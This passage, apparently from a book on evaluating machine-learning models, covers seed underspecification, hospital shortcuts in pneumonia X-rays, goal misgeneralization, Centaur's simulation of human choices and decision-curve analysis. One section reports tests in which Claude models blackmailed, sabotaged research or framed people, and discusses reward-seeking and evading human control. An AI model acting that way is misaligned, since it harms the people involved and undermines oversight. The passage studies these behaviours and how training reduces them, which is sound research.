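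### Changing only the random seed

If the sound feature were also right 95 percent of the time in training, held-out accuracy would give no reason to prefer either feature, and incidental details of training would determine which one the model used. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with about the same held-out performance. This is a problem when those models behave differently outside the held-out data.

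To look for this, they trained the same model repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed. They checked that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores, then gave them stress tests, which probe a specific behavior that matters in use. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They also made 30 copies of a larger model, BiT. These copies shared pretraining and differed only in how their final training on ImageNet began. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

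| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test set | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet, everyday objects in varied settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test set, and a copy's score on the ordinary set was little help in predicting its score on the pixelated images. The larger model was far more accurate on every stress test, but its copies varied even more than ResNet-50's when the contrast changed. The choice of seed hardly mattered on ObjectNet, however, where every copy of ResNet-50 lost about 50 points, so underspecification explains only a small part of that failure.

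In another experiment, they pretrained BERT, a language model, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The 100 resulting models were between 96.0 and 96.5 percent accurate. In the stress test, a pronoun could refer either to someone identified by profession or to another person, and the rest of the sentence showed which one it meant. For each profession, the researchers measured how much a model's answer changed with the pronoun's gender and compared this with the share of women in that profession in the United States.

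The correlation between the two ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, depending only on the seeds. Earlier research found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55 among models of different types, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of model. Accuracy was almost unrelated to reliance on gender, with a rank correlation of 0.08. A developer could therefore pick one of the less stereotyped models without giving up accuracy.

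An advantage of underspecification over structural failure is that removing the bad feature need not lower the score on the original test. D'Amour and colleagues give a preliminary example from models that predict kidney injury from hospital records. The original models were sensitive to the time of day, which partly reflects hospital routines. A version trained without the time stamps performed equally well on held-out data.

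More recent studies of seeds have mixed results. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained small language models of five sizes with nine new seeds each. Training went similarly across seeds, apart from a few outlying runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models with different seeds assign to the next piece of text. Larger models became more alike again late in training, but smaller ones never did. Models also agreed less on rare words than on common ones, which fits the idea that training determines a model's behavior least where the training data has the fewest examples.

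### A pneumonia model and its hospitals

In medical imaging, a shortcut can come from how researchers assemble their data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but only 1.2 percent from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0 percent from a network in Indiana.

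A model trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images. A rule that ignores the X-ray and gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher risk than every NIH patient had an AUROC of 0.861 on the held-out Mount Sinai and NIH images.

The rule does well because AUROC is based on pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. Based on the numbers in the full collections, about 73 percent of pairs have the image with pneumonia from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, and the rule gets all of these right. In another 25 percent, both images come from the same hospital, and the rule does no better than chance. The AUROC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86.

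X-rays contain enough information for a model to apply this rule. Networks that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital were right on more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The pneumonia model's results within each hospital also suggest that differences between the hospitals inflated its overall score. Its AUROC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients, compared with 0.802 and 0.750 for models trained on each hospital's data alone. Pooling the data raised the overall score but did not make the model noticeably better at identifying which patients within a hospital had pneumonia.

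An experiment supports this explanation. The team drew samples of 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals, while keeping the overall rate the same. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on held-out images. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model did better on held-out images but not in Indiana.

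The pooled model may still have been the best choice for Indiana, where the single-hospital models had AUROCs of 0.725 and 0.756. But these comparisons are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. Zech and colleagues also say they could not fully determine what else differed between the hospitals.

Testing a model on external data doesn't always reveal that it relies on a shortcut. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that recent models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and failed in new hospitals. They warn that a test on external data is not enough, because those data may contain the same shortcut. This could happen if two research teams both took positive cases from one kind of hospital and negative cases from another.

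### Evidence from newer models

These studies predate today's large models, but newer models show the same pattern. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from medical journals, each with a short case description and one or more images. On questions from *JAMA*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 both scored about 84.8 percent. Without the images, Gemini's score fell to 74.9 percent and o3's only to 82.7 percent. Gemini depended more on the images, which could not be seen from their equal scores.

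The text of some questions may be enough to answer them, so answering without the image is not necessarily a fault. The researchers therefore picked 175 questions from another journal, *NEJM*, that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 66.3 percent of these right with the image and 37.7 percent without it, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. The models may have used clues in the answer options or memorized published questions.

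For another 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent. They acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder. They also found that newer generations of models did better on the stricter tests, so the rising benchmark scores reflected some real improvement.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) made a larger comparison in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, testing 194 models that match images with captions. In one of their tests, UrbanCars, the models classify a car as a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. Each picture is a composite of a car, a city or country background, and a city or country object, such as a traffic light or a cow. These combinations give eight groups of pictures, and a model's worst-group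 accuracy is its lowest accuracy on any group.

Two of the models had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, 83.1 and 83.0 percent, but their worst-group accuracies were 86.4 and 31.2 percent. The lower figure is well below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two possible answers. Across all 194 models, ImageNet accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.68 with worst-group accuracy on a test with one shortcut, the association between gender and hair color. On UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, the correlation was 0.27. Composite pictures show cows and sedans together more often than they appear together in real life, so the 55-point gap does not estimate how much an ordinary user would lose in accuracy, but it does show how little ImageNet accuracy can reveal about reliance on backgrounds.

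### Goals that agree during training

The same ambiguity affects reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and receives rewards, and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right end of the level.

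"Reach the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" lead to the same behavior in every level where the coin is at the right-hand end, so testing on held-out levels of that kind cannot show which goal the agent learned. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently. They therefore distinguish a failure of capability, in which an agent can no longer act sensibly, from goal misgeneralization, in which it acts capably toward the wrong goal.

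Features other than position could also mislead an agent. Researchers trained one to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. Its training had not determined whether color or shape mattered. In another game, agents received rewards for opening chests and needed keys to do it. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys brought no reward.

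Anthropic met a related problem when training its Claude models to behave well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that place a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests on average. Most of the earlier safety training had consisted of ordinary chats and had worked well for chat, but in these tests the model acted on its own and used software tools.

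The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI had behaved well, which lowered the rate of misbehavior on the test to 15 percent. When they used responses that also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1 percent. Yet training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Because the training data now included cases like those in the test, a good result on the test was no longer much evidence of how the model would behave in unfamiliar situations.

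A quite different data set, in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face and the AI gives a thoughtful answer, worked better. It produced the same improvement on the dilemma tests with only 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 85 million for the largest set of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on it also did best of the compared models on the audits' overall measure of misaligned behavior. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, the rate of misbehavior was 19 percent.

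Other training that looked nothing like the tests also helped. Training on documents about those principles, combined with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65 to 19 percent. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises also sped up improvement somewhat, even though the tools were of no use in the exercises. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that teaching a model why an action is right generalizes better than showing it only examples of the action. They say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work, and that their audits cover a limited set of failures.

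### Larger and more varied training data

One could object that shortcuts come from narrow data, and that larger and more varied training sets will remove them. CoinRun offers good evidence for this. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent far more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to reach coins anywhere.

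Sarridis and colleagues also found that models trained on more data tended to have higher worst-group accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars. The correlation with model size was only 0.05. Models trained on one curated collection averaged 78.7 percent worst-group accuracy, against 54.1 percent for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to curation, though the two groups of models may also differ in design.

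Careful data collection can also keep shortcuts out. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for simple differences between COVID-19 and other X-rays in several collections. In a collection assembled by computer scientists, an image's sharpness and contrast helped predict its label. The problem did not appear in three collections curated by medical professionals.

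How much variety is enough depends on how well the shortcut works. In the two-feature example, suppose a share s of the training data comes from settings where the shortcut is right only half the time, and the model cannot tell the settings apart. The shortcut's accuracy in training is then

0.95(1 − s) + 0.50s = 0.95 − 0.45s.

The shortcut's accuracy falls below the sound feature's 85 percent only when s exceeds about 22 percent. With 10 percent of such data, the shortcut would still be right 90.5 percent of the time, more often than the sound feature. Two percent could be enough in CoinRun because going for the coin earned the full reward in every level, while running right earned less in the unusual levels and no more in the others. Even then, training does not always find the better rule at once. In a maze with cheese as the reward, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the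 corner after they began to vary the cheese's position, and it stopped relying on the corner only when the range of positions was quite large.

The training data also has to vary in the right way. The original CoinRun agents trained on many computer-generated levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the end. In the pneumonia study, adding data from a second hospital created a shortcut because the two hospitals had such different rates of disease. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that more data does not necessarily prevent shortcut learning, but less biased and more accurately labeled data can reduce it.

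Developers cannot easily vary training data to prevent a shortcut they don't know about. One possible alternative is to let a system keep learning in its new setting. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with a method called ACE saw levels with the coin in new places, without reward information, and learned to go for the coin.

Varied training may also leave a shortcut that works in every training environment. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when reinforcement learning favors reward-seeking, in which a system works out what will be rewarded and does it. A narrower habit, such as running right, earns reward in only some environments, while reward-seeking can earn it in all of them. In the model, more diverse training can therefore make reward-seeking the dominant strategy even if it was very rare at the start. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl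 dynamics* adds that the outcome can depend on which strategies a system tries early.

These are calculations about simplified systems, and the Claude experiments are evidence that varied training can improve behavior in unfamiliar situations. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training on decisions such as whether to evade human control, but warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. If a system did learn to seek reward, testing it in more environments like those used in training would not reveal this, because good behavior would earn the reward in all of them. A tester would need situations where seeking reward and doing what the developers intended lead to different actions.

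## Predicting people's choices and simulating people

A model can be unfit for a purpose even on the kind of cases it learned from, because people may use its output in a way the test did not cover. Centaur, for example, is a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. Its critics mostly accept its held-out scores but disagree with its developers about what else the model is good for.

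### Training and held-out tests

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, gathered 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. In one common type, the bandit task, a person repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. The team wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what appeared on each trial, the person's response and any feedback. They then fine-tuned Meta's large language model Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts, which means they continued its training on the new data. Only the participants' responses counted toward the training error.

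The team trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the other 10 percent. The score was the negative log-likelihood,

NLL = −(1/T) Σ log p(cₜ | hₜ),

where cₜ is the person's choice on trial t, hₜ is the transcript up to that point, and p is the probability that the model gave to the choice. Lower is better. An NLL of 0.44 means that the model typically gave a probability of e^−0.44, or 64 percent, to what the person actually did. The table converts the published scores in this way.

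| Test data | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Bandit task with three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur predicted new participants better than the specialized models in all but one experiment, but the comparison somewhat disadvantages those models. Psychologists usually fit such a model to one person and test it on more trials from the same person, whereas Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone. For the task with three options, they also had to reuse the specialized model's parameters from a task with two.

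Further tests support the claim that Centaur's predictions generalize. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that Centaur predicted people better than Llama on new tasks, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. For *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data. On held-out participants from familiar experiments, the eight most comparable models differed by only 0.028 in NLL, and all scored about as well as a 70-billion-parameter copy of Centaur. On 18 new experiments, the eight differed by 0.244. Their held-out scores would therefore give a researcher little help in choosing among them for a new experiment.

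Binz and colleagues concluded that a single model can capture human behavior in many domains. They describe Centaur as able to "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". In *Centaur*, the preprint of the same work, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) also propose using the model to try out experiments before recruiting anyone, to find the designs with the largest effects or estimate how many participants are needed. Trying out experiments this way would be simulation, but the scores in the table measure prediction.

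### One-step prediction and free-running simulation

In one-step prediction, the model receives a person's real history on every trial and predicts the next choice. Even if the prediction is wrong, the history for the next trial contains what the person did.

A simulated pilot study has no participants, so it has no such history. It needs free-running simulation, in which the model makes a choice, the experiment returns feedback, and both become part of the history for the next trial. The simulated choice ĉₜ comes from p(· | ĥₜ), where ĥₜ contains only the model's own past choices and their results. The experiment is unchanged, but the model may now be basing its choices on histories that no person produced. Binz and colleagues call this "open-loop" simulation, while some other researchers call it "closed-loop".

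A simple rule can do well at one-step prediction and fail completely as a simulation. Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines 100 times. Machine A pays out 80 percent of the time and machine B 20 percent, and these rates swap after trial 50. The person picks A for the first 55 trials, notices the change, and picks B for the remaining 45. The rule "same as last time" makes 99 predictions and gets 98 right, missing only trial 56. It is right again on trial 57 because the history now shows that the person chose B.

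If the rule runs alone from the same first choice, it picks A 100 times. On average, it wins 50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 50 times, while the person's choices win 50 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 + 45 × 0.8 = 77 times. The rule failed to predict only one choice, but that choice matters most in an experiment about adapting to change.

Adding some randomness does not fix this. A version that repeats the last choice with probability 98/99 switches once per run on average, but when it switches does not depend on the payouts. Over many runs that start on A, the share choosing A would fall gradually, to about 68 percent at trial 50 and 57 percent at trial 100.

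Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *mini-psych-agent*, make the general point that replaying a person's history can hide compounding errors, because the model never has to recover from its own unusual choices. If a model has a 2 percent chance on each trial of making a choice that no person would make, about 87 percent of its 100-trial runs will include at least one such choice. The one-step test provides no evidence about how the model behaves after that.

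A model can also simulate people well even if it is only modestly accurate at predicting their next choice. If people take the riskier of two gambles 30 percent of the time, apparently at random, no model can predict more than 70 percent of their choices. But a model that chooses the riskier gamble at random with a probability of 30 percent takes the risk as often as people do. A model that always chooses the safer gamble reaches that 70 percent limit but never takes the risk.

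### Running Centaur both ways

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on three tasks, using both one-step prediction and free-running simulation.

| Task | In the training data? | One-step prediction | Free-running simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | A similar task | Better than Llama | Weak response to the reversal, and none in some runs |
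| Horizon task | Yes | About as good as a standard learning model | None of the main effects seen in people |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | No | Worse than a specialized model | Many more errors than people make |

The reversal task works like the slot machine example, with a swap after trial 50. In some runs, Centaur chose the same machine throughout, much like the repetition rule. In others, it seemed to switch between the machines at random. Llama's one-step predictions were worse than Centaur's, but its own choices followed the reversal more closely. This task is weaker evidence about human behavior than the other two because the data for the one-step test came from a simple learning model, not people. However, people and animals are known to change their choices within several trials of such a swap.

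In the horizon task, the experimenter dictates the first four choices between two machines, and the person then makes either one or six free choices. People with six choices left explore more, because they still have time to use what they learn. Centaur's simulations did not show this effect, or a rise in good choices over the six trials comparable to people's. In the card sorting test, people must discover a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Centaur kept applying old rules, and abandoned correct ones, much more often than people do.

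Namazova and colleagues call Centaur a significant step toward predicting behavior, but not yet a reliable simulated participant. Their simulations were fairly small, with 32 runs on the reversal task and one run for each of 31 participants on the horizon task.

Binz and colleagues had also run free-running simulations, which they describe as a much stronger test than one-step prediction, and their results were better. On the horizon task, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points per choice, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored about as much as they did. The second simulation used the two-step task, in which a person picks a spaceship that usually flies to a particular planet and then looks for treasure there. Some people repeat choices that led to treasure, some plan using what they know about the routes, and some mix the two. Centaur's runs showed the same range of strategies. In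 the third simulation, Centaur predicted the moves of either people or an artificial agent in economic games. Like the human participants in the original study, it predicted people better than the agent, with 64 percent of moves correct compared with 35 percent.

The two teams partly disagree about the horizon task, because one found human-like exploration and the other found no horizon effect. The teams measured different things, and a model can earn a human-like average while making its good choices on different trials than people do, but this does not fully explain the disagreement.

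In another comparison, Centaur fell between people and ordinary AI systems. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, had it do three tasks, including card sorting, and measured features such as how often it repeated a choice after a win. Its average distance from people was 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 to 1.65 for three leading AI models. A classifier trained to tell people from other AI models classified 44 percent of Centaur's sessions as human, compared with at most 20 percent of the leading models' sessions. Each task lasted at most 10 trials, so small deviations had little time to accumulate.

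### A benchmark with separate scores

*S1CogBench* (Hou, November 2026) scores prediction of human choices separately from a model's own play. It tests Minitaur, a version of Centaur with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. Centaur's developers say that Minitaur generalizes less well, so its failures may not occur in the larger model.

On card sorting, Minitaur predicted people's choices best among the seven openly available models, though only slightly better than guessing. When it played by itself, it sorted 28 percent of the cards correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing and 50 percent for people. Of the seven models, Nox sorted cards best, with 32 percent correct, but it predicted people's choices worse than guessing would. On the horizon task, Nox was the best at both predicting people's choices and playing by itself.

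In another bandit task, where the better option changes from time to time, Minitaur chose the same option on all 800 trials. The probability it gave that option ranged from 56 to 93 percent, so its estimate did respond to events, but the benchmark always selected the more probable option. If the benchmark had drawn choices at random according to Minitaur's probabilities, Minitaur would sometimes have picked the other option. The way a researcher turns probabilities into choices therefore affects the result of a simulation but not the NLL.

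A model can also play well without playing like a person. In the horizon task, Nox made the better choice on 86 percent of its free choices, compared with 75 percent for a learning model fitted to people. And a model can predict choices well on average but miss the effect that an experiment was designed to measure. People with six choices left were 10 percentage points more likely to try the less familiar machine first than people with one choice left. Given the same histories, eight models predicted differences between −0.5 and 2.6 points. One of them, Minitaur, had an overall NLL of 0.409, close to the 0.400 of the model fitted to people.

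Comparing simulations with people is difficult when a model gets into situations that few people have been in. Cao and colleagues therefore train a separate neural network on human data for each of 25 tasks and use it to estimate how likely a person would be to make the model's choice after the same history. They checked these networks on people's recorded histories, so using them on unusual histories requires the further assumption that they are accurate there too.

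### Removing the instructions

Simulating a new experiment requires a model that responds to the experiment's instructions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur does this on the four tasks where it predicted people best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J.

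Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models on all four tasks, both when it had no instructions and when it had the misleading order. When it had only the past choices, it did so on two. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical patterns and does not truly understand the instructions. They also found that it predicted significantly better with the original instructions than with any of the altered versions, so it does use some of the information they removed.

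The misleading order is a doubtful test of understanding. The transcript showed a participant who was pressing other keys too, and a good predictor of that person should disregard an order they are clearly not following. But this also shows how much a real history helps. A free-running simulation starts without one, so the model has to work out what to do from the instructions and the first trial.

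Oh and Gobet tested more directly whether models like Centaur only use shortcuts in the sequence of past choices. They kept the layout of each transcript but replaced the details of the stimuli and feedback with generic text. Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7 percent of the information their models had learned and left the predictions worse than chance. Past choices alone therefore cannot account for the models' accuracy. This result comes from one-step prediction with their smaller models, not Centaur itself.

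### Prediction and explanation

Binz and colleagues also present Centaur as a step toward a unified theory of the mind. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) object that nobody had severely tested Centaur on the effects psychologists use to tell theories apart. They say it lacks the basic limits of human cognition, and so behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. More generally, they argue that matching human behavior in every experiment would not by itself explain why people behave as they do.

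*Not Even Wrong* (Orr and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls Centaur a step toward a model of behavior without cognition. It argues that Centaur could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, including data that people did not produce. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support. Other language models, given a description of the two-step task but no training on it, fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, in some cases with no significant difference. If models with such different training fit equally well, the fit cannot show which of them, if any, works the way people do.

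A model can help researchers find an explanation even if it doesn't provide one itself. In one study, people chose between two products that four experts of varying reliability had rated. Binz and colleagues had another language model propose a rule: choose the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In these cases, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The team replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the strict rule scored 181.7, the weighted average 71.7, and Centaur 72.5.

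This use requires only one-step prediction, and it produced a rule that a psychologist can read and test. The fit makes the rule look somewhat better than it is, because the team revised the rule after looking at choices from the same participants. A test on new participants would show how much of the improvement is real.

Centaur's developers have said little in direct response to their critics. Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's findings but had not received a reply when it published its article. Namazova and colleagues thank Binz for feedback on their evaluation. The closest thing to a reply is a later paper, *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026), which calls a good fit to choices "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of cognition.

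Binz and Schulz introduce CORE, a model built from established ideas about memory and learning. It predicted people better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. When they ran it as a free-running simulation, it reproduced 50 of 67 effects that the original studies had reported, including all 11 on exploration but only 7 of 12 on language and social judgment. Bowers and colleagues wanted this kind of test, but the experiments came from the same collection as CORE's training data, and the count does not apply to Centaur.

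### Searching for theories with simulated people

An imperfect simulation can still be good enough for some purposes. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) used Centaur in place of human participants in an automated search for psychological theories. The team includes contributors to both the Centaur paper and Namazova and colleagues' critique. The task was to choose between two products described by up to five features of varying reliability.

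The search began with two well-known theories. In one, people choose based on the most reliable feature that differs between the products, and in the other, they choose the product that is better on more features. In each of 25 rounds, AI agents designed experiments for which the two current theories made different predictions, collected Centaur's choices, and rewrote the theory that fitted those choices worse. The researchers then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with people that the search had not used. They measured error as the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing a product. The square root of this error gives the typical size of a miss.

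| Theory | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Best final theory from Centaur's choices | 0.021 | 14 percentage points |
| Other final theory from Centaur's choices | 0.034 | 18 points |
| Most reliable feature decides | 0.110 | 33 points |
| Count the features | 0.161 | 40 points |

Two theories from an earlier search using human participants did slightly better, each with an error of 0.018. But that search had used these same ten experiments, which gave its theories an advantage.

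Jagadish and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a search of this kind requires less of a simulator than measurement does, because the simulator needs to be accurate only where the theories disagree. Suppose one theory predicts that 80 percent of people will choose a certain product, and another predicts 40 percent. If 75 percent of people choose it and Centaur's simulations give 65 percent, the simulations are off by 10 points but still favor the more accurate theory. If the theories predict 80 and 70 percent, and 77 percent of people choose the product, the same error gives 67 percent and favors the less accurate theory. They therefore recommend switching to human participants once the theories' predictions become similar.

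Planning an experiment requires more accuracy. The number of participants a study needs is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the effect. If a simulation makes the effect look twice as large as it is, researchers will recruit only about a quarter of the people they need.

The product task also did not test Centaur's known weaknesses. It was close to experiments in the training data, it gave no feedback, and no choice affected a later trial. Under those conditions, free-running simulation requires little more than one-step prediction. The search was a single run on one type of task, so it does not show that Centaur could support a search for theories of learning, where each choice affects what happens next.

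| Purpose | Test it needs | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a new participant's next choice in a familiar experiment | One-step prediction on held-out participants | Centaur beat specialized models in all but one experiment |
| Predict choices in a new experiment | One-step prediction on experiments outside the training data | Better than Llama on average, but worse than a specialized model on card sorting |
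| Find choices that a theory misses | One-step prediction, then a test of the revised theory on new people | The revised rule fitted as well as Centaur in one study, without a test on new people |
| Replace participants when planning an experiment | Free-running simulation, compared with the size of effects in people | Mixed on the horizon task, good on the two-step task, poor on reversals and card sorting |
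| Search for theories | Tests on people of theories found by simulation | Successful for product choices without feedback |
| Explain how people choose | Evidence about the mechanism, beyond a good fit | Not established for Centaur |

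## Predicting outcomes and making decisions

Researchers use Centaur to study how people choose, but most medical prediction models exist to help someone decide, for instance, whether to operate or which patients should get extra care. A test can use the right patients for such a purpose and still measure the wrong thing. Accuracy, for example, counts every error equally, which is one of the six assumptions Hutchinson and colleagues identified, but the people making the decision usually care much more about some errors than others.

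### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients will have a heart attack if nobody treats them, and the clinic has two rules for deciding whom to treat.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks found (true positives) | 40 | 80 |
| False alarms (false positives) | 20 | 180 |
| Heart attacks missed (false negatives) | 60 | 20 |
| Healthy patients left alone (true negatives) | 880 | 720 |
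| Accuracy | 92% | 80% |

Rule A is more accurate, but rule B finds twice as many of the patients who need treatment. The clinic may be willing to treat 160 more people who don't need it in order to reach 40 more who do if the treatment is a cheap pill with mild side effects, but probably not if it is major surgery.

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a simple way to include this judgment in a score. They start from the risk at which a patient would just opt for treatment, here called the threshold t. Let b be the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have a heart attack, and h the harm of treating someone who would not. At a risk of exactly t, the expected benefit and the expected harm are equal:

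t × b = (1 − t) × h, so h/b = t/(1 − t).

A patient who would accept treatment at a risk of 10 percent therefore regards one unnecessary treatment as a ninth as bad as one needed treatment is good. The net benefit of a rule is the number of true positives per patient, minus the number of false positives per patient weighted by this ratio:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

At a threshold of 10 percent, which might suit the pill, rule A has a net benefit of 0.040 − 0.020/9 = 0.038, and rule B has 0.080 − 0.180/9 = 0.060. At a threshold of 50 percent, which might suit the surgery, the weight is 1, so rule A has 0.040 − 0.020 = 0.020, and rule B has 0.080 − 0.180 = −0.100. The clinic should use rule B for the pill and rule A for the surgery, although the patients and the predictions are the same in both cases.

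A net benefit of 0.060 means the rule does as much good as finding 60 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, so a negative value means the clinic would do better without the rule. The two rules are equally good at a threshold of 20 percent. Rule B is worse than treating nobody at thresholds above about 31 percent and worse than treating everyone at thresholds below about 3 percent.

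Choosing a rule by accuracy is the same as choosing it by net benefit at a threshold of 50 percent. The number of correct decisions is TP + (900 − FP), so accuracy in this example is 0.9 plus the net benefit at 50 percent. A clinic that picks the more accurate rule counts a missed heart attack and an unnecessary treatment as equally bad, perhaps without realizing it.

Other common measures also leave out what the treatment does. Balanced accuracy is 69 percent for rule A and 80 percent for rule B. Ranking rules by balanced accuracy is equivalent to setting the threshold at the share of patients who have the event, here 10 percent. F1, which many machine learning researchers use for rare outcomes, combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct. It is 0.50 for rule A and 0.44 for rule B. A developer could therefore justify either rule with a standard measure without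 considering what the treatment does.

### Ranking and calibration

A model that predicts probabilities can serve patients with different thresholds. The clinic treats everyone whose predicted risk is at least the threshold t, which determines both who gets treatment and how much a false alarm counts. A decision curve plots the net benefit over a range of thresholds, next to the curves for treating everyone and treating nobody.

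Net benefit depends on a model's calibration as well as its discrimination, the ranking ability that AUROC measures. Suppose half of the clinic's 1,000 patients have a 5 percent risk and the other half a 15 percent risk, which again gives 100 expected events. The table compares three models at a threshold of 10 percent.

| Predicted risks in the two groups | Discrimination | Calibration | Patients treated | Net benefit |
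|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | Good | Good | The 500 at higher risk | 0.028 |
| 2.5% and 7.5% | Equally good | Poor | Nobody | 0 |
| 10% and 10% | None | Good on average | Everybody | 0 |

At this threshold, halving every risk makes a model as useless as giving everyone the average risk.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, distinguish four levels of calibration. A model has mean calibration if its average predicted risk equals the overall event rate. Weak calibration also requires that the predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too close together. Moderate calibration requires that among patients with a predicted risk of, say, 20 percent, 20 percent have the event. Strong calibration requires this for every combination of patient characteristics in the model, which is practically unachievable.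 A model that gives everyone a 10 percent risk, when 10 percent of patients have the event, has moderate but not strong calibration.

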